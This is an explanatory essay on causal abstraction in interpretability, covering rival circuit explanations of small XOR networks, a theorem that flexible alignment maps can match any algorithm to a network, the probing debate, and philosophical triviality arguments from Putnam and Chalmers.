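Deletion checks whether a circuit can produce the behaviour without help, while replacement checks whether anything outside the circuit can still change the output, so replacement is not simply the better test. In the doubled network, each matched pair can produce the behaviour alone, but each can also interfere with the other. Someone who wants a working part and someone who wants a full list of the parts that matter would reasonably choose different circuits.

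"Which Circuit is it?" applied increasingly demanding tests to circuits from one XOR network. The first tests measured only outputs, using noisy inputs and larger values, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). Two leading circuits, numbered 34 and 44, remained tied. When the network was trained without noise, its circuits differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. Circuit 44 did better than circuit 47 on noisy inputs but worse on larger ones.

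In the network trained with noise, the researchers changed the activations inside the two leading circuits. Circuit 34 matched the full network's responses slightly more closely than circuit 44. Extreme changes to neurons outside the circuits disrupted both, even though a complete explanation should not depend on those neurons.

In the fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, they swapped values between a "clean" run on one input and a "corrupted" run on another. They scored the circuits in four ways:

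| Score | Values swapped | A good circuit should | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's clean values, into the corrupted run | Bring back the clean output | Several perfect scores |
| Necessity | The circuit's corrupted values, into the clean run | Disrupt the clean output | Several perfect scores |
| Completeness | Clean values from outside the circuit, into the corrupted run | Leave the clean output missing | Circuit 34 alone scored highest |
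| Independence | Corrupted values from outside the circuit, into the clean run | Leave the clean output in place | Circuit 34 alone scored highest |

Both scores that broke the tie concern the neurons outside the circuit, which is also where the smaller circuits in the doubled network fail. So stronger tests remove at least some of the ambiguity.

Some ambiguity remained, however, because "Circuit 34" names a set of neurons, and there were several ways to choose the connections between them. The leading choices tied on all four scores, and in some pairs neither choice contained the other. The experimenters suggest that tests on activations may have reached their limit here and that the next step is to study the weights. Since the experiment covered only one network and one task, it is hard to say how often stronger tests would narrow the explanations even this much.

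### When is a neuron a logic gate?

Even if better tests left only one circuit, it would still need an interpretation, and the standard that Méloux and colleagues tested seems rather permissive. If a neuron has four different activations on the four inputs, the threshold can go in three places, giving three possible gates. Six such neurons would allow up to 3⁶ = 729 combinations before the consistency check.

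That check also considers only the combinations of values that occur on real inputs. In the network with output h₁ − 2h₂, no input gives h₁ the value 0 and h₂ the value 1. The two gates "h₁ AND NOT h₂" and "h₁ XOR h₂" differ only in that case, so the output neuron could be computing either one. An interchange intervention can create the missing case by copying h₂ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on the base input (0, 0). The output is then 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, which counts as a 0. XOR would have given 1, so the neuron is computing "h₁ AND NOT h₂". Adding interventions to the second search might therefore have removed many of the 535.8 interpretations. But the what-then-where searches did use interventions, and both algorithms still passed.

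*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, illustrates this with an XOR network that has three hidden neurons (n₁, n₂ and n₃). They use a steep S-shaped activation function, so their activations are always close to 0 or 1. The first copies input a, the second copies input b and the third computes a AND b. The output neuron switches on when n₁ + n₂ − 2n₃ is greater than one half. Deleting any of the hidden neurons makes the network give at least one wrong answer.

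In the post, a professor gives the network to two imaginary students, Alice and Bob. Alice splits the sum into (n₁ − n₃) + (n₂ − n₃). The first term is 1 when a is on and b is off, and the second is 1 when b is on and a is off. The output neuron switches on if either term is 1, so Alice calls it an OR gate. Bob uses n₁ + n₂ − n₃, which equals a OR b, and 1 − n₃, which is 1 unless both inputs are on. The output neuron switches on only if both terms are 1, so Bob calls it an AND gate.

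These are the two XOR formulas from the beginning. One of them failed in the network with two hidden neurons, but three neurons keep all four inputs distinct, and both formulas can reach an IIA of 100%. When a researcher swaps any zeros and ones into Alice's two variables, the output neuron adds them up and computes their OR. When the researcher does the same with Bob's variables, the output neuron computes their AND. Each variable is a combination of neurons, so the researcher has to change one combination while holding the other fixed, and three neurons make this possible.

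Some of these swaps need activations that the network could never produce. For example, when the base is (1, 1), all three neurons are at 1, and copying in Alice's first variable from (1, 0) means raising that variable from 0 to 1. If n₂ and n₃ stay as they are, n₁ has to be 2, although its function never exceeds 1. Someone could reasonably reject a test that relies on such values. Other ways of making the swap avoid the problem in this case but cause it in others.

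### Do the explanations really conflict?

*Paper Spotlight* concludes that both students are right and that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective. The example supports the first claim better than the second. Alice and Bob name different gates, so their explanations are incompatible in Méloux and colleagues' sense. But they always agree about what the network will do, since both start from the same sum and only group its terms differently.

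A stricter researcher could insist that every variable have its own neuron. That would exclude both readings, because Alice and Bob each use n₃ in both of their variables, and would leave only a neuron-by-neuron description. The output neuron computes (n₁ OR n₂) AND NOT n₃, which looks like Bob's answer, but by the distributive law this is equivalent to (n₁ AND NOT n₃) OR (n₂ AND NOT n₃), which looks like Alice's. The network performs this step in a single addition with no smaller gates inside it, so Alice and Bob are disagreeing about how to divide up a single operation.

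This kind of disagreement differs from the one in the doubled network, where several circuits ran the same algorithm and could all be present together. The counts of 85, 535.8 and 159 don't distinguish between the two kinds. They show that many explanations pass the tests, but they probably overstate how many substantially different accounts of the network there are. Even so, a researcher who published Alice's diagram as the mechanism would be omitting the fact that Bob's passed the same tests.

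Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could adopt stricter criteria or combine several. They also accept that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, and that interpretability may turn out like other sciences where several valid theories coexist.

The search probably understates part of the problem. It tested two algorithms, and it could cover every mapping only because the set of mappings was finite. Infinitely many invertible functions can mix a layer's activations, and each is another way a rival algorithm might fit.

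## Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues covers mappings that use any invertible function of a layer's activations. Under five assumptions, the proof constructs a suitable mapping for any algorithm that solves the task, which shows that little of the match comes from the network.

### Alignment maps

The strictest way to match an algorithm to a network, called constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own neurons. It requires dividing the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for the leftovers, and translating the activations of each variable's group into a value of that variable. Matching interventions on the network and the algorithm must then always have matching effects. The groups matter because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned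 Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. The OR/AND formula is a constructive abstraction of the first XOR network.

Matching each variable to a group of neurons is often too strict, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may involve many neurons. A distributed abstraction first applies an alignment map, an invertible function that turns each layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. It then matches each variable to a group of these coordinates. To intervene, researchers apply the map, replace some coordinates with their values from another run, undo the map, and let the network continue from the resulting activations.

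Alice's reading of the three-neuron XOR network fits this description. Her map turns n₁, n₂ and n₃ into n₁ − n₃, n₂ − n₃ and n₃.

Researchers usually find alignment maps by training them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, and training adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. The original method used only rotations and found a perfect alignment for a simple equality task. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. DAS leaves some coordinates unassigned, for activity that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025)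 calls functionally irrelevant, but the proof requires these coordinates.

Nobody can test every possible value of every coordinate. Researchers usually swap in only values that the network produces on real inputs, possibly after earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues call these interventions input-restricted.

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states that any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network, if the following assumptions hold:

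1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every layer can still lead to every output. For each output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network choose it without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
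5. The network solves the task.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer, from input to output, and assigns each variable a single coordinate. If a layer has no variables, the map leaves its activations unchanged. Otherwise, the map must handle both the states that occur before any swap in that layer and the new combinations that swaps create.

There are only countably many states of the first kind. The map gives each of them a code number in every coordinate, and no two states share a number in any coordinate. This is possible because there are more real numbers than items on any countable list. Since the network has lost no information, a single coordinate is now enough to identify the input and any swaps in earlier layers. That coordinate therefore determines the value of whatever variable is assigned to it.

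A swap mixes code numbers from different runs. The swapped coordinates identify the source inputs, and the spare coordinate still identifies the base input, so together they determine what the algorithm would output after the same swap. The map then turns this mixture back into activations. These can be any activations, as long as no two mixtures get the same ones. In the proof, the map sends each mixture to activations from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's output.

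There is always another suitable setting of the activations. If one setting leads to an output without a tie, so do all settings close enough to it, because small changes to the activations have small effects. Uncountably many settings are therefore suitable, while the real states and the mixtures account for only countably many.

### The construction on four inputs

A small change to the first XOR network makes it meet all five assumptions. Let h₁ = max(0, 2a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), with output h₁ − 3h₂. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), h₁ is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so no two inputs share activations. The values of h₂ are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 0. As before, any output above one half counts as a 1, so the network computes XOR.

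The candidate algorithm is the rival formula, which computes one intermediate variable, v = a AND NOT b, and outputs v OR (NOT a AND b). When v is matched to a single neuron, the algorithm and the network agree on only 10 of the 16 swaps, as in the original network.

The alignment map replaces h₁ and h₂ with two coordinates: p, which encodes the variable v, and q, which is spare. Both coordinates equal 1 on the input (0, 0), 2 on (0, 1), 3 on (1, 0) and 4 on (1, 1). The variable v is 1 exactly when p is 3.

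When the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), swapping p gives p = 3 and q = 1, a combination that never occurs on a real input. In the algorithm, v takes the value 1 from the source, so the output is 1. The map must therefore turn p = 3 and q = 1 into activations that make the network output 1, such as h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0. The table gives suitable activations for every swap. Each cell shows h₁ and h₂, followed by the network's output.

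| Base input | Source (0, 0), p = 1 | Source (0, 1), p = 2 | Source (1, 0), p = 3 | Source (1, 1), p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), q = 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 5, 0 → 1 | 0, 2 → 0 |
| (0, 1), q = 2 | 6, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 7, 0 → 1 | 8, 0 → 1 |
| (1, 0), q = 3 | 0, 3 → 0 | 0, 4 → 0 | 2, 0 → 1 | 0, 5 → 0 |
| (1, 1), q = 4 | 0, 6 → 0 | 0, 7 → 0 | 9, 0 → 1 | 3, 1 → 0 |

On the diagonal, the source and the base are the same, so those four cells contain the network's real activations. The other twelve can be chosen freely. The network's answer now matches the algorithm's on all 16 swaps, so the IIA is 100%. The remaining points of the plane can go anywhere that keeps the map invertible.

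The same method works for any other choice of v. For example, v could be a copy of a, with output v XOR b. The coordinates p and q would still identify the source and the base, and only the answers needed in the twelve free cells would change. The network contributes only a boundary to those cells, h₁ − 3h₂ = 0.5, with plenty of room on both sides. The answers come from running the algorithm by hand while filling in the table.

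### How plausible are the assumptions?

Countable inputs are a safe assumption for language models, because text consists of finite strings of tokens, and for digital images, because a fixed number of pixels can take only finitely many values. If inputs could be any real numbers, the states the network actually reaches might be as numerous as the available activations, and the argument that some activations always remain unused would fail.

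The original XOR network loses information because it produces the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so p could not distinguish between them. Transformers may avoid this problem in practice. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) treats language models as invertible on the inputs they actually receive, although it notes that their attention and normalisation steps can't be inverted in general.

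There is now good evidence for that view. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct in every layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended the guarantee to trained models. They showed that, with smooth activation functions, random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing a model in which two prompts collide, meaning that they lead to the same internal state. There were no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. The guarantee can fail if two tokens have identical embeddings or if the model uses coarsely rounded numbers. It also covers only states produced by real prompts, whereas the proof of Theorem 1 needs the states created by swaps to stay distinct in later layers as well.

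The assumption that every output stays reachable is probably close to true for language models. If an output were unreachable, the map would have no network state for swaps that require that output. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many standard transformer blocks can produce any output vector, for almost all settings of their weights. The last step, which turns a vector into a score for each token, could still make some tokens unreachable. For example, if the vector were a single number h and three tokens had the scores −h, 0 and h, the token scoring 0 could never have the highest score without a tie. According to earlier work that Sutter and colleagues cite, language models can have such tokens in theory but rarely do in practice.

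The algorithm must also fit in the network, so it can't have more successive steps than the network has layers. Small candidate algorithms easily fit into large models. The spare neuron q matters because, without it, swapping p would erase all information about the base input, which the algorithm still needs to compute NOT a AND b.

Finally, the network has to solve the task because each cell on the diagonal uses the same input as source and base. The swap then changes nothing, and undoing the map has to return the original activations, so no alignment map can correct a wrong answer on that input.

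### Networks that fail the task

The diagonal is a small part of the table, so a map can score very well on a network that fails the task. Suppose we subtract 4 from the output of the example network, making it h₁ − 3h₂ − 4. The outputs on the four real inputs are then −4, −3, −2 and −4, so the network answers 0 every time and is right on half of them. But the activations in the twelve free cells still give the right answers. For example, h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0 give 1, which is above one half. Only two of the 16 swaps go wrong, so the IIA is 87.5% even though the network gives the same answer for every real input.

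The gap widens with more inputs. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, the source and the base would be the same in one pair out of 1,000, so a map built this way would have an IIA of at least 99.9%. A high IIA on such a network doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a perfect score only if the network solves the task.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen in a trained language model. In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender. But a model's activations may contain one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes plural verbs more likely. An alignment map can join the two into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between sentences then changes the verb as if gender determined its number, although the model never works this way in ordinary use. In the paper's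 experiments, even linear maps could do this.

### What trained maps can do

To see whether training could find such maps, Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks which of them to swap. The linear map rotates or reflects the activations. The non-linear map is a neural network that is exactly invertible by design, and adding layers or neurons makes it more flexible.

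The main task was hierarchical equality. The input consists of four vectors, and the right answer is "true" if both halves contain a matching pair or neither does. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. One candidate algorithm checks both pairs and compares the results, while another stores only the result for the left pair. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher could easily take as evidence of where the network represents the comparisons. The drop disappeared with the non-linear map, which gave close to perfect IIA in every layer.

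The non-linear map also worked on untrained networks with random weights. The best of five runs had an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. All the swaps in training and testing were between separately generated inputs, so the map hardly ever had to reproduce a network's ordinary wrong answer.

A different experiment is more telling because the researchers knew what the network was supposed to be doing. The task was to compute (A AND B) OR (B AND C), where A, B and C each state that two vectors are equal. One algorithm follows this formula, with A AND B and B AND C as its variables. The other computes B AND (A OR C), which always gives the same answer, with B and A OR C as its variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to carry the variables of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another network to carry those of the second. Then they looked for both algorithms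 in that layer of each network:

| Algorithm trained into the network | IIA of that algorithm, simpler maps | IIA of the other algorithm, simpler maps | IIA of both, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A AND B) OR (B AND C) | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| B AND (A OR C) | About 100% | About 65% | 100% for both |

The identity and linear maps distinguished the algorithm that training had put in the network from the other algorithm, but the non-linear map did not. The simpler maps had an advantage, however, because the training had, by design, placed each variable in its own neurons.

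Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. The model reads a short story about two people, say Juana and Kristi, in which Kristi gives something to someone, and must continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm had a perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. It also fitted the two smaller models after full training, though less accurately.

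The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training to the end. Linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's ability improved.

### Where the maps failed

None of the maps tested worked for one hierarchical equality algorithm, which copies the first vector and does the rest of the work in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. Theorem 1 suggests that a suitable map should exist if the network has kept the first vector distinguishable, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether it had. Across 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated with ten random seeds, no two inputs had the same activations in any layer. The network had kept the information, but only as very small differences in activations. In the third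 layer, the closest inputs with the same answer were about 270 times closer together than the closest inputs with different answers.

The problem seems to have been the map's limited capacity. Its IIA on its training examples exceeded 99% when it trained on only 1,000 swaps, but never rose above 55% when it trained on the full set of 1,280,000. This makes it likely that the map was memorising the smaller set. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it depends on complete information about the network and every input.

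Memorisation also seems to explain some of the results on random language models. In the main experiment, training and test sentences differed but could share names. With separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version of the same model, the non-linear map still had a perfect IIA and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names can therefore reveal when a map has learned the task by itself. Such a test may not separate two rival algorithms in a trained network, because maps for both might work on new inputs.

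A failed search is also weak evidence that no map exists. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment with five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, they couldn't find a good map for one of them, although it had learned the task. They suspect the map needed better training. On a small random model, training the map made no progress for about 2,000 steps before the error suddenly dropped, so a researcher who had stopped early would have concluded that the algorithm didn't fit.

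### The dilemma and the dispute over probes

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that networks sometimes encode variables this way. If they allow any map, almost any algorithm can be matched to the network. Nobody has a principled way to choose how complex a map to allow.

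A similar dispute began several years earlier over probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a powerful probe succeeds, the activations may represent parts of speech in a usable form, or the probe may have learned to compute them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed also training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which it can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe's selectivity is 26 points and the other's is 5, so the simpler probe's success is better evidence about the network.

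Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues took the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argued that, in terms of information, probing for a property is no different from learning to predict it, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, to get the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later recommended keeping a control, and found that randomising the labels and randomising the representations were equivalent controls. Sutter and colleagues regard the dispute as unresolved, and control tasks are still in use. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a way to check whether a probe has relied on spurious features.

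A probe can show only that information is present, while an intervention can show that changing it affects the network's behaviour. But interventions don't solve the earlier problem, because Theorem 1 shows that a flexible alignment map can supply both the variable and its effect.

The problem is also harder to accept for alignment maps than for probes. With the best possible probe, we conclude that activations contain a great deal of information, and a layer can contain information about many properties without contradiction, whereas the best possible alignment map leads us to conclude that the network runs many incompatible algorithms. So someone could agree with Pimentel and colleagues about probes and still want to restrict alignment maps. Pimentel also coauthored Theorem 1.

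In the Pythia results, the scores of linear maps rose with the model's ability, which makes a restriction to linear maps look sensible. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear representations and otherwise trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity. Without any restriction, every network that meets the assumptions would count as running every algorithm for its task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this conclusion to older triviality arguments in philosophy.

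## Does that theorem make talk of implemented algorithms empty?

If a network runs every algorithm for its task, naming one of them tells us only that the network solves the task. Philosophers faced a similar problem in debates about minds and computers. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. John Searle claimed in 1992, as Shagrir recounts, that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. These arguments threatened the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, because if Putnam was right, the theory would imply that a rock has a mind.

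### A rock as a computer

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's construction. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside constantly alter the rock, so Putnam assumed that its exact physical condition never repeats. Let s₁ stand for all the conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on up to s₇. Now say that the rock is in state A whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state B whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through the machine's states in the right order. Another grouping turns the same rock into a machine that cycles through three states:

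| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state machine | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

The rock contributes nothing except seven conditions that differ from one another. The pattern of letters comes entirely from whoever assigns the labels.

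### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objected that the labels match only one run, while a machine's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a condition with no label. Many machines also have states that a particular run never reaches, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

These gaps were easy to fill. Chalmers showed that a system can run any automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting starts a new sequence, which can stand for states that the other sequences miss. But an automaton without inputs has only one possible future from each state, so it doesn't take much to run one.

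For automata with inputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that any system with the right outputs for its inputs runs every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs 0 and another that works out whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, someone can label each possible record with the state the prime tester would have reached by then, even though the machine doesn't seem to be testing for primes. These labels work for every input, including those the machine never receives.

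Chalmers concluded that an automaton's states need internal structure. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, such as [on, off, on], and each value must belong to its own region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of values, so changing one region has to affect the others as the rules specify. A single record of the inputs is therefore no longer enough to implement the automaton.

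A system could still meet the definition without really implementing the algorithm if every region kept a record of all the regions. With three regions, these records would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers thought such a system was probably physically impossible, but accepted that even its logical possibility showed a flaw in the definition.

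Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. Chalmers had already accepted that a rock can match a single sequence. The remaining dispute is whether a mind depends on what a system would have done given other inputs. Interpretability researchers can largely avoid that dispute because they can run a network on those inputs and observe what it does.

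### Why the problem came back

Alignment maps are much harder to dismiss than Putnam's labels. The map in the four-input example works for every input and every swap and gives the variable v its own coordinate, so it meets the requirement that an implementation hold in counterfactual cases.

The map doesn't meet the requirement for separate regions, because p and q each depend on both neurons. Someone could reject it for that reason, but the same requirement would exclude many explanations that researchers want to keep. One is the match for hierarchical equality that they found using rotations, whereas a search for groups of neurons found no match.

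Chalmers suspected that his rule was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move a value from place to place. But he warned that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system could determine each component's value, the requirement of separate, interacting components would no longer constrain much. The proof by Sutter and colleagues relies on this kind of mapping. Because no layer loses information about the input, each layer acts as an input memory. The value of every coordinate also identifies a whole input, much like the regions in Chalmers's cheating system. The network doesn't have to grow to store this record, because the proof treats activations as real numbers, which can hold unlimited information.

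### Two circuits for one task

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones. They nevertheless accept a permissive definition, on which a system implements an algorithm if some translation of the system has that algorithm as a constructive abstraction, and they are willing to allow any translation. Their reason is that, on a widely held view, a causal explanation describes what would happen if things were different and how to control the outcome. The maps in the theorem do both, at least in principle, because they specify how to change one variable while leaving the others alone, and the network then responds as the algorithm predicts.

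What Geiger, Harding and Icard deny is that every implemented algorithm is a good explanation. They illustrate the difference with two circuits built from XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. Both circuits take four inputs and check whether the two pairs are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does:

- The two-stage circuit computes B₁ = A₁ XNOR A₂ and B₂ = A₃ XNOR A₄, and then outputs B₁ XNOR B₂.
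- The one-step circuit computes D₁ = A₁ XNOR A₂, but its output is a copy of D₂, which works out the whole answer directly from the four inputs.

In the one-step circuit, D₁ affects nothing. Yet the circuit translates perfectly into the two-stage one if B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = D₁ XNOR D₂. This works because D₂ always equals B₁ XNOR B₂, so XNORing D₂ with B₁ gives B₂. The translation is reversible, so it loses no information.

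The difficulty appears when someone intervenes. Each simple change to the two-stage circuit requires rewiring the other one:

| Change to the two-stage circuit | Matching change to the one-step circuit |
|---|---|
| Set B₁ to 0 | Set D₁ to 0 and make D₂ compute A₃ XOR A₄ |
| Set B₁ to 1 | Set D₁ to 1 and make D₂ compute A₃ XNOR A₄ |
| Set B₂ to 0 | Leave D₁ alone and make D₂ compute A₁ XOR A₂ |
| Set B₂ to 1 | Leave D₁ alone and make D₂ compute A₁ XNOR A₂ |

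Suppose all four inputs are 0, so both circuits output 1. Setting B₁ to 0 in the two-stage circuit changes its output to 0 XNOR 1 = 0. Setting D₁ to 0 in the one-step circuit has no effect by itself, but if D₂ also computes 0 XOR 0, the output becomes 0 too. The matching change in the one-step circuit can also depend on earlier changes. If someone has already set B₂ to 0, setting B₁ to 0 corresponds to fixing D₂ at 1, whatever the inputs.

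Interventions usually fix a variable's value, but these replace the rule that computes it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to cover such changes. The extension lets researchers describe distributed variables, but it also lets them say that the one-step circuit implements the two-stage algorithm.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron like D₁ to an English language model. The neuron's activation is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing connections, so it never affects the output. An alignment map can still use it to make gender appear to control the verb, as in the earlier example of "is" and "are". Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

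### What a good explanation predicts

Most people would hesitate to say that the one-step circuit really runs the two-stage algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this hesitation to our standards for good explanations. If the only aim were to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one time, they find it hard to see what the two-stage explanation would lack. But researchers usually see only a sample of a system's behaviour, and they also want to know how it will handle new inputs, related tasks and further training.

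Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, either "same" or "different". If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the two results, we would expect her to cope when arrows replace the faces. She only has to recognise whether the arrows point the same way, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. If she fails, the algorithm at best describes how she handles shapes and faces.

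Predictions about further training could differ between the two circuits. Suppose the rule for the first pair changes from "equal" to "both 1". The two rules disagree only when A₁ and A₂ are both 0, which is the case for four of the 16 possible inputs. Changing one row of the truth table for B₁ corrects all four in the two-stage circuit, whereas D₂ in the one-step circuit has a separate row for each. If training changed one row at a time, a single example could correct the two-stage circuit, provided the change occurred in B₁, but it would correct only one of the four answers in the one-step circuit. Someone who described the one-step circuit as a two-stage one would therefore expect it to learn faster than it does.

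### Evidence from a language model

For the link with prediction, Geiger, Harding and Icard mainly cite experiments by Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested whether a variable found on familiar prompts could predict when a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They used five tasks, each with a candidate algorithm from earlier research, and located the algorithms' variables using distributed alignment search with linear maps.

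Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether the model's answer to a new prompt is right. In indirect object identification, for example, the model has to give the name that appears only once, and the key variable records whether that name came first or second. The researchers run the model on the new prompt, copy this variable into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and look at the outputs. If the correct answer to the new prompt is the first name, each familiar run should now output its own first name. The more often this happens, the higher the predicted probability that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

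Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations. Half the answers in each test set were right. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, the table gives the best of several versions.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
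|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name appears once? Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice exam, with a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refusing questions about Harry Potter, with longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

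Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' scores. Its advantage was generally smaller on familiar kinds of prompts, where some probes did as well or slightly better.

The location of the information usually mattered too. With Chinese names, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.806, while a probe on the remaining activations scored 0.541. But when the researchers rephrased the same task, the probe on the causal variable scored lower, at 0.665 compared with 0.749. The evidence for causal variables is therefore strong on average but doesn't hold in every setting.

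These results support the claim that some implemented algorithms help predict behaviour. They are less useful for choosing between algorithms, because Huang and colleagues didn't test rivals that fitted the same model equally well. The researchers also didn't compare linear maps with non-linear ones or retrain the model, so the results don't show which kind of map predicts better or how well an explanation still fits after further training.

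### Does prediction leave only one algorithm?

Two algorithms that solve the same task give the same answer to every input, including new ones, so researchers can't use an algorithm alone to predict which inputs a network will get wrong. They also need the algorithm's mapping to the network, which shows where to check whether a variable has the right value.

This makes new inputs a good test of mappings. Huang and colleagues found that a higher IIA generally came with better prediction, except when IIA was close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, perhaps because the model computed them easily whether or not its final answer was right. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the better predictor when two locations have a similar IIA. The maps that fitted an untrained language model also failed on inputs with new names.

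Rival algorithms can still both fit the test inputs, as they did with non-linear maps in the network trained to compute B AND (A OR C). Those inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs, and inputs that differed more might have distinguished the two algorithms. But no new input could distinguish Alice's account of the three-neuron XOR network from Bob's.

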